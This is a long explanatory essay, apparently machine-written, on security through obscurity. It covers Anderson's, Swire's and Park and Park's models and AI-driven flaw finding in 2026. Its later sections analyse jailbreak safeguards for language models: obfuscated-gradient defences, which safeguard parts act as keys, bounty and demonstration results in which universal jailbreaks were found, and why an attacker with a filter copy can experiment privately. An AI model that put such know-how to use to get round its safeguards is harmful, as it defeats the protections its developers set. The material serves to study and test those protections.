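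- Another paper claimed a fast attack on HAWK that nobody had implemented. Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, wrote the program and found that one of the paper's four unproven assumptions was wrong.

A working demonstration makes an attack much easier to check. Anyone can check a recovered HAWK-256 key, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack on seven-round AES was correct, because nobody can run it. If AI systems produce such claims faster than people can check them, there may still be too few reliable readers even when there are plenty of attackers.

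Finally, somebody must be able to act on what readers find. Competitions make this easy, since designers can still change or withdraw an entry. In February 2026, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026) announced an attack that weakened eight of the 11 versions of the SNOVA signature scheme. NIST kept SNOVA in the competition that May, and its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) gave all remaining teams a chance to submit new specifications. A manufacturer can't revise millions of locks already on doors in this way. If it publishes the design without paying anyone to examine it or planning how to replace faulty locks, thieves may be the only people with a good reason to read it.

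## When hiding a design helps the defender

Hiding a design makes its flaws harder to find, both for thieves and for people who would have reported them. Whether the owner gains depends on which group the secrecy slows down more. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a 2002 paper by Ross Anderson, showed that under simple assumptions the two effects cancel, so open and closed systems end up equally secure. Anderson did not think real systems meet these assumptions. His result is useful because anyone who claims that secrecy helps or harms a particular product has to say which assumption fails there.

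### Why the two effects can cancel

Anderson took his argument from the study of software reliability. A large program contains many flaws, and some take far longer to hit than others. Let ε be the rate at which a tester who tries inputs at random hits a particular flaw. The chance that the flaw is still undetected after t hours is e^(−εt), so a flaw with a rate of 0.1 an hour takes ten hours to find on average. Testers therefore remove the easy flaws early and leave many that are rarely hit.

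In a well-tested program, the density of flaws with rate ε is roughly K/ε, where K is lower if the code was better to begin with. Adding up the flaws that remain after t hours of testing gives the rate at which an attacker succeeds:

∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

Doubling the testing halves the rate of successful attacks. Similarly, engineers had already noticed that a complex program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

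Now suppose that the maker hides the source code, the version of a program that people can read, and that each flaw then takes λ times as long to find. If the testers had already finished, only the attackers lose time, and their rate falls to K/(λt). If the testers also had to work without the code, they left more flaws behind:

∫ (ε/λ) × (K/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε = (K/λ) × (λ/t) = K/t.

With K = 1, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 4, attackers need 10,000 hours for each success against the open program. They need 40,000 hours if the testers have the code and they don't, and 10,000 hours if neither group has it.

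The same calculation works if secrecy slows the testers by a factor d and the attackers by a different factor a:

rate of successful attacks = (K/t) × (d/a).

For a given amount of testing, hiding the code helps the owner when a is larger than d. A company might expect this of its own products, because its employees can read the code and outsiders can't. Anderson doubted that this advantage would last. A few dozen employees may test a large product for months, but tens of thousands of customers then try early versions without the code. He expected the customers' testing to far outweigh the employees' even if λ were 100.

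The result assumes that the program has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately. It therefore fits an operating system better than a cipher or a door lock, where a single flaw may be enough to break it.

### What breaks the symmetry

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's argument, lists more than a dozen ways in which real systems differ from the ideal. Several concern timing. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search Linux's public code to see whether it applies, but an attacker may have to build test cases and special tools before trying it on Windows. The delay helps customers only if the maker of the closed program uses it to fix the flaw. According to one study Anderson cites, IBM fixed flaws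 in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them.

Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may also write it more carefully, which lowers K, and users of open programs may be better at reporting faults. But the most effective testers are often hostile, and evaluators paid by a maker seldom try as hard. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky enciphered the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could not subscribe legally, worked hard to break the system.

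Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. He inferred that better code or better testing was compensating for Linux's smaller number of users. This is weak evidence, since the number of reported flaws depends on how many people look for them and report them.

Flaws may not be independent either. For some 20 years, banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs, and few people outside the payment industry looked at them, though some of the manuals were online. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. If the processors had been less obscure, people might have found these related flaws one by one, while there was still time to redesign the hardware.

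Attackers also have an advantage when a program has many rare flaws, because they need only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker finds some flaw after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the one the attacker will use. The security engineer Eric Rescorla argued along these lines that publishing and fixing such flaws may do net harm, because the repairs hardly make the program safer, while publication makes it easy to attack copies that haven't been updated.

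Makers' incentives are usually an argument for openness. In Anderson's experience, security companies preferred to keep quiet about flaws and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television publicity. He once gave a maker nine months' notice before publication, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. If such a company keeps its design secret, it can slow its own repairs as well as the attackers. In Anderson's formula, t is then smaller than it would have been, which can cancel any gain from a larger a.

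### Attackers who learn from one another

The attackers in Anderson's calculation learn nothing from each other's attempts. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor at Ohio State University, considered what happens when they do. He observed that computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, and he proposed a model of when each slogan is right.

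Swire's model, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls "semi-mathematical", ranks its quantities as high or low without attaching numbers. One of them, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. The number of attempts attackers can make and whether many targets share the same defence also matter. Secrecy helps the defender most when attackers get few attempts, learn little from them, and cannot use what they learn elsewhere. Swire's example is surveillance, where an eavesdropper gains a great deal from staying hidden.

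A hidden burglar alarm shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that it catches nine out of ten burglars who don't know where it is, and none who do. Ten burglars each try one house:

- If every house has its alarm in a different place, the alarms catch nine burglars on average.
- If the alarm is always in the same place, and the first burglar to escape tells the rest, the average falls to 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9.
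- If the burglars can buy the same alarm in a shop and study it at home before the first burglary, it catches none of them.

An attacker can buy and test most software sold to the public, just as he can an alarm on sale in a shop. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, made this objection to Swire in an exchange preserved in *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), arguing that an attacker can run a program as many times as he likes and would "never need more than one copy". Swire replied that this isn't always possible, for example when the program runs on somebody else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access to it. Aitel's argument holds for a word processor, which an attacker can study indefinitely in private, while Swire's holds for a bank's server, where every experiment may alert the bank.

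### Secrecy as an added layer

Even people who reject secrecy as a main protection usually hide something, such as the times of a guard's rounds or the positions of sensors. Swire's conditions suggest that these are good things to hide. They work as keys, like the randomly placed relockers in some safes, because they can differ from one site to the next. The owner can also change them easily.

Network defenders use a similar trick called a honeypot, a decoy machine set up only to let its owner watch whoever breaks in. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, explains the advantage with a game in which two players fight over territory and see only part of each other's moves. A defender who only guards his border has to protect every point, while the attacker can choose the weakest. A defender who gives up a little ground can lure the attacker into an area he can watch. Once the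 attacker is inside, the defender has the advantage, because the attacker has to hide every sign of his presence to avoid detection.

The model, which Dusko Pavlovic calls a toy, assumes that the attacker takes every bait and that the defender can survive losing some ground. A careful thief may recognise a decoy, but the model still explains why hiding a trap can help the defender more than hiding a weakness, since an attacker who runs into the trap reveals himself.

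Secrecy adds protection only if the owner keeps up the other defences. Suppose these stop 99 in 100 attempts, and a hidden trap stops nine in ten of the rest. Together they let through one attempt in 1,000, or one in 100 if the secret leaks. Now suppose the owner relies on the trap and lets the other defences decay until they stop only 90 in 100 attempts. Only one attempt in 100 gets through while the trap stays secret, so he may not notice the decline, but one in ten gets through once the secret leaks.

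Hiding a sensor also barely reduces outside scrutiny, because reviewers can still examine the type of sensor and how it works, whereas hiding the whole design may drive them away.

### Who bothers to examine a closed system

Anderson treated the amount of testing as given, but people choose which systems to examine. A design that takes a lot of work to examine may deter honest researchers sooner than thieves, who expect to earn more. Park and Park (2026) model this as a game in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

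Each searcher in the game chooses one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs k. The first to find a flaw gets a reward. Honest searchers report the flaw so that the maker can fix it, while malicious ones exploit or sell it. In-Uck Park and Sunoo Park assume that malicious searchers get a larger reward, because criminals can earn a fortune from a flaw while honest researchers usually get professional credit or a modest bounty. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no searcher could do better by changing only their own.

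A small example has one open system, one closed system and two equally skilled searchers. Each searcher is malicious with probability 0.1, and neither knows the other's type. Success is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 3 to an honest one. If both examine the same system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. A searcher who examines a system alone always finds the flaw.

Let k be 2, and suppose that malicious searchers choose the closed system and honest ones the open system. A searcher at the closed system then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95, and one at the open system with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55. Their expected gains are:

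| Searcher | From the closed system | From the open system |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 × 0.95 − 2 = 7.5 | 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 |
| Honest | 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 | 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 |

Neither type of searcher gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. No honest searcher examines the closed system, and a malicious searcher breaks it whenever at least one of the two searchers is malicious, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

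If examining the closed system costs 6, a malicious searcher who had it to himself would gain 10 − 6 = 4. He expects 10 × ½ = 5 from competing for the open one, so everyone chooses the open system. The next table adds two lower costs. At k = 1, about 7 per cent of honest searchers also pay to examine the closed system. At k = 0, both systems are open and the searchers pick one at random.

| Cost k | Closed system: malicious finder first | Closed system: honest finder first | Open system: malicious finder first | Open system: honest finder first |
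|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 18% | 12% | 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

In this example, a little secrecy is the worst choice for the owner of the closed system, because it keeps out honest searchers but not thieves. A lot of secrecy keeps out both and moves the thieves to the open system. But the flaw is still there, and if the cost later falls from 6 to 2, the owner's risk rises from zero to 19 per cent.

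With two searchers, Park and Park find that whoever finds the flaw in the closed system is more likely to be malicious than whoever finds the one in the open system, provided that searchers' skills vary and the malicious reward is at least twice the cost k. If k is more than half the reward, perhaps nobody examines the closed system at all.

Park and Park's larger models have many searchers, whose motivation has no upper limit, so no amount of required effort deters everyone. If there are enough searchers, and malicious ones are more common among the most highly motivated, a closed system is more likely than an open one to fall to a malicious searcher and less likely to have its flaws reported. When a fifth of searchers are malicious, estimates of how many are enough range from an average of six to an average of 4,303. The high figure applies when honest and malicious searchers have nearly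 the same motivation, skill matters a great deal, and the closed system takes a lot of effort to examine. Park and Park consider these estimates very conservative.

If what anyone can gain is limited, the result holds only when that limit is high enough compared with the cost of examining the product. Secrecy could therefore still protect a product that is expensive to take apart and worth little to a thief.

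### The assumption that reading open code is free

The most questionable assumption in the model is that examining an open system takes no effort. Park and Park defend it by pointing out that people sometimes find flaws by accident, and they need it to be true of only some honest searchers, however few. But they acknowledge that the result may not hold if everyone has to make even a small effort. With very many searchers, only the most motivated would then examine any system, and the mix of honest and malicious searchers could become the same for open and closed systems. They expect open systems to remain safer for realistic numbers of searchers, but their proof does not cover this case.

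In the small example, an open design can hurt the defender when both systems cost more to examine. With 3.5 added to both costs in the k = 2 case, the open system costs 3.5 to examine and the closed one 5.5. Honest searchers can gain at most 3, so they examine neither. A malicious searcher expects 10 × 0.95 − 3.5 = 6 from the open system if other malicious searchers also choose it, compared with at most 4.5 from the closed one. Malicious searchers now break the open system 19 per cent of the time, and nobody examines the closed one.

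The extra effort reverses the ranking even though the closed system is still harder to examine by the same amount. OpenSSL was in a similar situation before Heartbleed, when its code was public but hardly any honest reader had a reason to spend weeks on it. Under the model, makers who publish a design without making it easier to read or rewarding honest readers have little reason to expect openness to help.

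### Was this the first rigorous model?

Park and Park describe their work as the first rigorous modelling of security by obscurity. That claim is too broad, because Anderson had already derived a precise answer in 2002 to whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. Park and Park cite his other work on the economics of security, but not this result, Swire's model or Pavlovic's paper. A narrower claim seems fair, since Anderson, Swire and Pavlovic did not work out how honest and malicious searchers would divide themselves between open and closed systems.

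Pavlovic had also asked how hard it is to invent an attack on a design that everyone can read, a question that the later model leaves out. He wrote that cryptographers had stopped assuming that an attacker has unlimited computing power but still treated the attacker as "an omnipotent programmer" who will find any practical attack that exists. To measure the difficulty of finding an attack, he proposed the logical distance from a system S to an attack A, which is the running time of the shortest program that turns a description of S into the instructions for A. S is logically secure if its distance to every attack is large.

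He gives the example of a bank account that holds a million dollars and is protected by a system nobody could break without proving that P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP is a famous open problem in computer science, and a proof would earn a million-dollar prize. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, so an attack may well exist. But the best mathematicians have failed to find a proof, and a thief who found one would leave the bank with a proof worth more than the money he took.

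In this example the design is public and only the attack is obscure. Logical distance formalizes how much searching an attacker who already knows the design must do to find the attack. Pavlovic left important details of the definition for later work, and it gives engineers no practical way to measure the distance for a real program. The distance also depends on who is searching, since a better searcher may take a few hours to find an attack that no human has found in decades.

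### Closing code in 2026

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which found the attack on HAWK, also found old flaws in established software that human reviewers had missed for years. Cal.com closed its code in April because it was worried about AI-driven searches for flaws. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, then ordered its code repositories to be made private from 11 May for the same reason.

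Anderson's formula shows why a sudden improvement in search tools is dangerous even if everybody can use them. Suppose testers have spent 10,000 hours on a program, and a new tool then finds flaws ten times as fast. Attackers who use it succeed ten times as often as before, because the earlier testing was done at the old speed. To get back to the old level of risk, the maker needs the equivalent of 100,000 hours of testing at the old speed, which means 90,000 more, or 9,000 with the new tool. Until then, hiding the code could protect customers by slowing the attackers down.

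This is the best argument for what Cal.com and NHS England did, but it supports closing the code temporarily for intensive testing more strongly than closing it permanently. A maker who hides the code without running the new tools on it benefits only while attackers have trouble getting the code or working without it.

Critics of the closures replied that copies of the code already exist. Anyone who downloaded a public repository before it closed can still search that version for flaws, so for old code a is close to 1 and hiding it achieves almost nothing. This argument is weaker for code written after the closure. Anderson points out that experienced testers look for flaws in recent additions, and that source code makes those additions easier to identify. An attacker with only an old copy can't see what has changed.

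Another reply was that AI systems can read compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which makers usually distribute software. If they do this well, a also falls towards 1 for new code. This matters most for programs that customers install. A service that runs only on its maker's servers gives attackers no program to take apart, which is the exception that Swire described to Aitel. Closing the code may therefore protect an online booking system for longer than it protects a phone app.

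Critics also warned that closing the code would drive away honest reviewers. The effect depends on how much of the testing they did. If outsiders did three quarters of the testing on new code and all of them leave, closing the code helps the maker only if a is above 4. Anderson quotes values of 3 to 5 for mature systems, but these predate AI tools. If AI reduces a to 1.5, the maker has to keep at least two thirds of the testing to break even. Closing a repository that no outsider ever read loses no review, and a company can replace some lost review by running AI tools on its own code. Neither Cal.com nor NHS England seems to have published figures on how much useful review outsiders provided.

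Park and Park's model gives another reason for caution. AI makes closed systems easier to examine, so an owner who was safe because nobody bothered to look may move from the bottom row of the table to the row above it, where only thieves look. Park and Park add that AI may make flaws easier to exploit, and so more profitable for criminals, and that honest researchers may lose motivation if nobody fixes what they report. Both changes would strengthen the case for openness in their model. The case would also be stronger if open code became easier to read, because the model's assumption that reading it takes no effort would be closer to the truth. They have not yet modelled the effects of AI explicitly.

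Since the closures, the main difficulty seems to have shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. Park and Park report that the backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing because people still have to check what AI tools find and release reliable repairs, and they are struggling to keep up. They cite an August 2026 post in which Anil Madhavapeddy claims, in the title, that "just a rumour of a bug" is now enough to find an exploit. If he is right, publishing a repair in a public repository can put users at risk until they install it. This risk is a more urgent form of Rescorla's old worry, and a reason to keep a repair private for a few days, which a project can do without hiding the rest of its code.

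No published figures appear to show whether either closure has reduced attacks. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the wider question, and suggest that one reason is that it is hard to know what would have happened to an open system if its maker had closed it. In 2002 Anderson proposed studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com could become such a case if people keep developing its last public code. A simple count of reported flaws would be misleading, because fewer people can look for them in the closed version. Researchers would learn more by counting break-ins, or by giving the same testers equal time with each version.

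## Testing AI safeguards as if the attacker knew them

Even a fully published defence can resist attack for a while if something in it makes the attacker's tools give misleading results. Machine-learning researchers learned this in 2018 from image-recognition programs. Developers of language models now tell some of their testers how a safeguard works and let them change their attacks as they go.

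### Hidden gradients

A classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Attackers usually make one by following the gradient, a list of how much a small change to each pixel value would change the classifier's score.

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight of size 0.01, positive or negative, and adds up the results. The numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 0.031. If he follows the gradient, every change pushes the score in the same direction, so the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95. If he chooses directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017. Following the gradient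 therefore moves the score about 55 times as far.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading conference. The designers claimed that their defences held even in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the whole classifier and the defence. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Some of these included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others altered each picture at random, or passed it through so many stages that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

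The defences had made the weakness harder to find without removing it, and their designers mistook that difficulty for strength. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to break six of the seven defences completely and the other in part. Under these attacks, four of the defences, when used alone, classified none of the altered pictures correctly.

The attacker could not know in advance how the random defences would alter his picture, but this uncertainty did not protect the classifier as a secret key protects a cipher. A single adversarial example could fool the classifier under most of the random alterations, whereas a wrong guess at a cipher's key does not help an attacker read the message.

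The two remaining defences had usable gradients but were not strong either. Their classifiers, which had been trained on adversarial examples, kept 47 and 15 per cent accuracy under attack.

The paper also lists warning signs, such as an attack without access to the classifier's internals doing better than one with full access. Extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker, so in that case the tester has probably used the knowledge badly.

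These defences are now mainly of historical interest, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines "obfuscated gradients" as a standard term. The same problem has returned with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences that had looked strong could fail against attacks adapted to them.

### Which parts of a safeguard work like keys

Developers add several safeguards to a language model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give an answer those safeguards are meant to block. The table sorts the parts of this system by what a developer can do once attackers know them.

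| Part | What it is | Replacement after exposure | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Very costly, and nobody can recall a stolen copy | Design |
| System prompt | Instructions the developer puts before each conversation | Minutes, but users may extract the new one too | Design |
| Filter rules | A list of forbidden content, and the classifier trained on it | Retraining and retesting | Design |
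| Thresholds | The scores at which a filter blocks an answer | Immediate, but few settings are usable | A very short key |
| Account checks: credentials | Passwords and proof of identity | Cheap, one user at a time | Key |
| Account checks: detection rules | How the developer spots suspicious users | Fairly cheap | Design |

Losing the weights is the worst case, because a thief can run the model on his own computers, without the developer's filters or account checks. A system prompt is easy to replace but hard to keep secret, so a developer should assume that attackers have read it. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, somebody posted what he said was the prompt of Anthropic's model Fable 5, though the company has not confirmed that it is genuine.

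Filters are much easier to replace than hotel locks, since they run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak then led the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July the model was available again with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A patient attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, he would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The account checks therefore have to stop him from making that many attempts.

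Keeping a filter's threshold secret offers little protection because the developer can't set it freely. If it is too strict, the filter refuses harmless requests. An early Anthropic filter would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too many requests for a usable product.

The usual argument against relying on a secret design is weaker when the design is easy to replace. But a new filter helps only if it lacks the old one's flaw. A classifier retrained by the same method on similar examples may well miss the same attacks, whereas a new random key is unrelated to the old one. Felten's objection also applies to everything in the table except the credentials, because nobody can calculate the odds that an attacker will figure out how a filter works.

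The questions developers use to test their filters are more worth keeping secret. For its later tests, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave testers the four old ones for practice.

### Why testers should know the defence

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance to those attacks. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques on each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in some field. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of effort on each.

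These are estimates of the effort needed to find an attack, and they help identify weak safeguards. They are much less informative about the two models that passed, because other developers already defend against the techniques on the list. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

Telling testers how a defence works lets them spend more of their time attacking it. In a bounty that Anthropic ran in 2024, active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. If a tester had needed 20 of those hours to work out what kind of filters he faced, he would have had about six left to attack them. A criminal or a foreign government may have months, so testers need a head start if a short test is to resemble a long attack.

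Testers also need to adapt their attacks to the safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters that Anthropic trained on examples written by language models from a list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. On a prepared set of attacks, including types absent from the training data, the filters cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. But within a week of the announcement, a participant in a public demonstration found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who worked on the next version, warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their filters to a limited set of cases.

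### The invited bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic tested its filters in 2024 with an invitation-only bounty on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and in February 2025 with a demonstration that anyone could join. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of the demonstration. The table also includes the test of the successor system that Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026.

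| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, 2025 | Successor's bounty, reported 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 | Number not published |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Success criterion | One jailbreak that answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all eight questions | One jailbreak that answers all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
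| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four participants answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | No universal jailbreak |

The invited bounty and the demonstration took similar amounts of effort but ended differently. One reason may be that participants in the demonstration learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while most invited testers could submit, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. The filters probably differed too. The invited bounty used the prototype that would have refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, and by the time of the demonstration Anthropic had a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the different results entirely to opening the test to the public.

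Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four participants did in the last two. If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, it could truthfully have announced that hundreds of people had tried and failed.

One report in the 2024 bounty had also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced this to a mistake in how it had installed the filters, and didn't count the report against them. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a customer needs the whole system to work, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in any part of it.

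### What should count as a success

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the 2024 bounty asked for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues used the stricter criterion because they were worried about non-experts attempting long scientific projects, who need reliable, detailed help at nearly every step. If such a person has a 0.6 probability of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the probability of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

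This is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, but people can combine partial ones. The paper pools each tester's own reports, and even the best tester got fully detailed answers to no more than six of the ten questions. But it does not pool reports from different testers. At the half-detail standard, at least four reports answered even the hardest question, so someone with all the reports would have had some answer to every question. The paper argues that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Still, a criminal group could share results that competing bounty hunters would keep to themselves.

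Developers and outsiders also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to Kovacs. Hobbs and the Bramah firm argued similarly over whether his success counted. A shared severity scale would help. Business Standard's *AI jailbreak* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first version of one for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

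### Bounties in 2026

Testers of the successor system were given more help than the 2024 testers, including sample questions with their marking schemes. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious jailbreak (one that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions). In Anthropic's version of the older design, testers had found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, including four that got answers to every question.

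The rate of serious finds fell by almost three quarters, but the newer rate is based on only one find, which is very little evidence. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average. If finds occur independently, the chance of one or none is e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7), or about 12 per cent, even with no improvement. The result is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement than this calculation suggests, because the testers had better information and larger rewards.

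Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version of the filter without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anyone who saw only the bounty's result would have thought the filter stronger than it was.

Several programmes have opened since then:

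- In March 2026 Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered accepted testers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, with free access to its latest model and the filters then in use.
- In April OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000.
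- In October the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several companies, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether anyone had won. All findings in its programme are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prize has been claimed. A higher reward may attract better testers, but the amount the company will pay for a jailbreak may have little to do with how hard one is to find.

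Researchers have few other places to report a jailbreak. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers things like evading account bans but excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no bounty at DeepSeek and one at Google that excluded jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* complains that researchers must be accepted to a programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and be judged by a marking scheme they have not seen. Anthropic has partly addressed the last complaint by sharing earlier questions and marking schemes with its testers.

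### The case for withholding filter details

Sharma and colleagues published the general method behind their filters and described the architecture to the invited testers, but left some details out of the paper "to preserve system security", without elaborating. A fuller case for withholding details follows from how Anthropic says it would respond to real attackers. It would watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them, and update the filters if those users had found a flaw.

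That response works only if attackers have to experiment on the company's servers. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 10,000 blocked requests and the company suspends an account after 50. The attacker then needs 200 accounts, and any of them may give him away. If he had an exact copy of the filter, he could experiment at home and contact the company only once he had a working jailbreak. Swire expected secrecy to help most when attackers can't experiment privately like this.

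The argument supports withholding the filter's weights and thresholds more strongly than withholding its general method, which attackers can partly infer from what it blocks. It also depends on the filter still working reasonably well if the details leaked. None of Anthropic's published bounties has tested this. The testers knew the architecture but could reach the filters only through the ordinary interface, so they had less knowledge than the white-box attacker of 2018. Their results reflect both the filters' strength and the extra effort of finding weaknesses without the details. Anthropic could separate the two by giving a few trusted testers a complete copy of the filter and publishing how much faster they succeed.

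Anthropic's confidentiality terms go further than this argument requires. They forbid participants to disclose details of the filters and any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's, which is a reason to delay publication until other developers have had time to respond, or to publish without the method. But a permanent ban also prevents outsiders from learning how many jailbreaks testers have found and how long the company took to fix them, and neither figure would help anyone attack a filter.

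## Judging AI safety claims whose details are withheld

When a developer claims that a filter resists jailbreaks, outside testers can at least attack the filter. Many other safety claims rest on internal measurements that nobody outside the company can repeat.

### One claim from a system card

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) states that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development. Anthropic tracks this because AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to make each new model safe. A doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company wrote for itself.

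The card's executive summary adds that external testing produced consistent findings, but it does not name the testers or give a figure for the speedup. Like a lack of reported attacks, consistent findings mean little if the tests could not have detected a doubling.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a much more thorough check. It studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

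METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

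| Date in 2026 | Where the figure appears | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2, possibly more |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5, but no sustained doubling due to AI |
| November | METR's assessment | About 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.62 to 2.28 |

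The September figure of 1.5 comes from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's figure covers progress from all causes, while the September claim concerns only the part due to AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace is x times the old one, AI alone then accounts for a speedup of

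1 + 0.8 × (x − 1).

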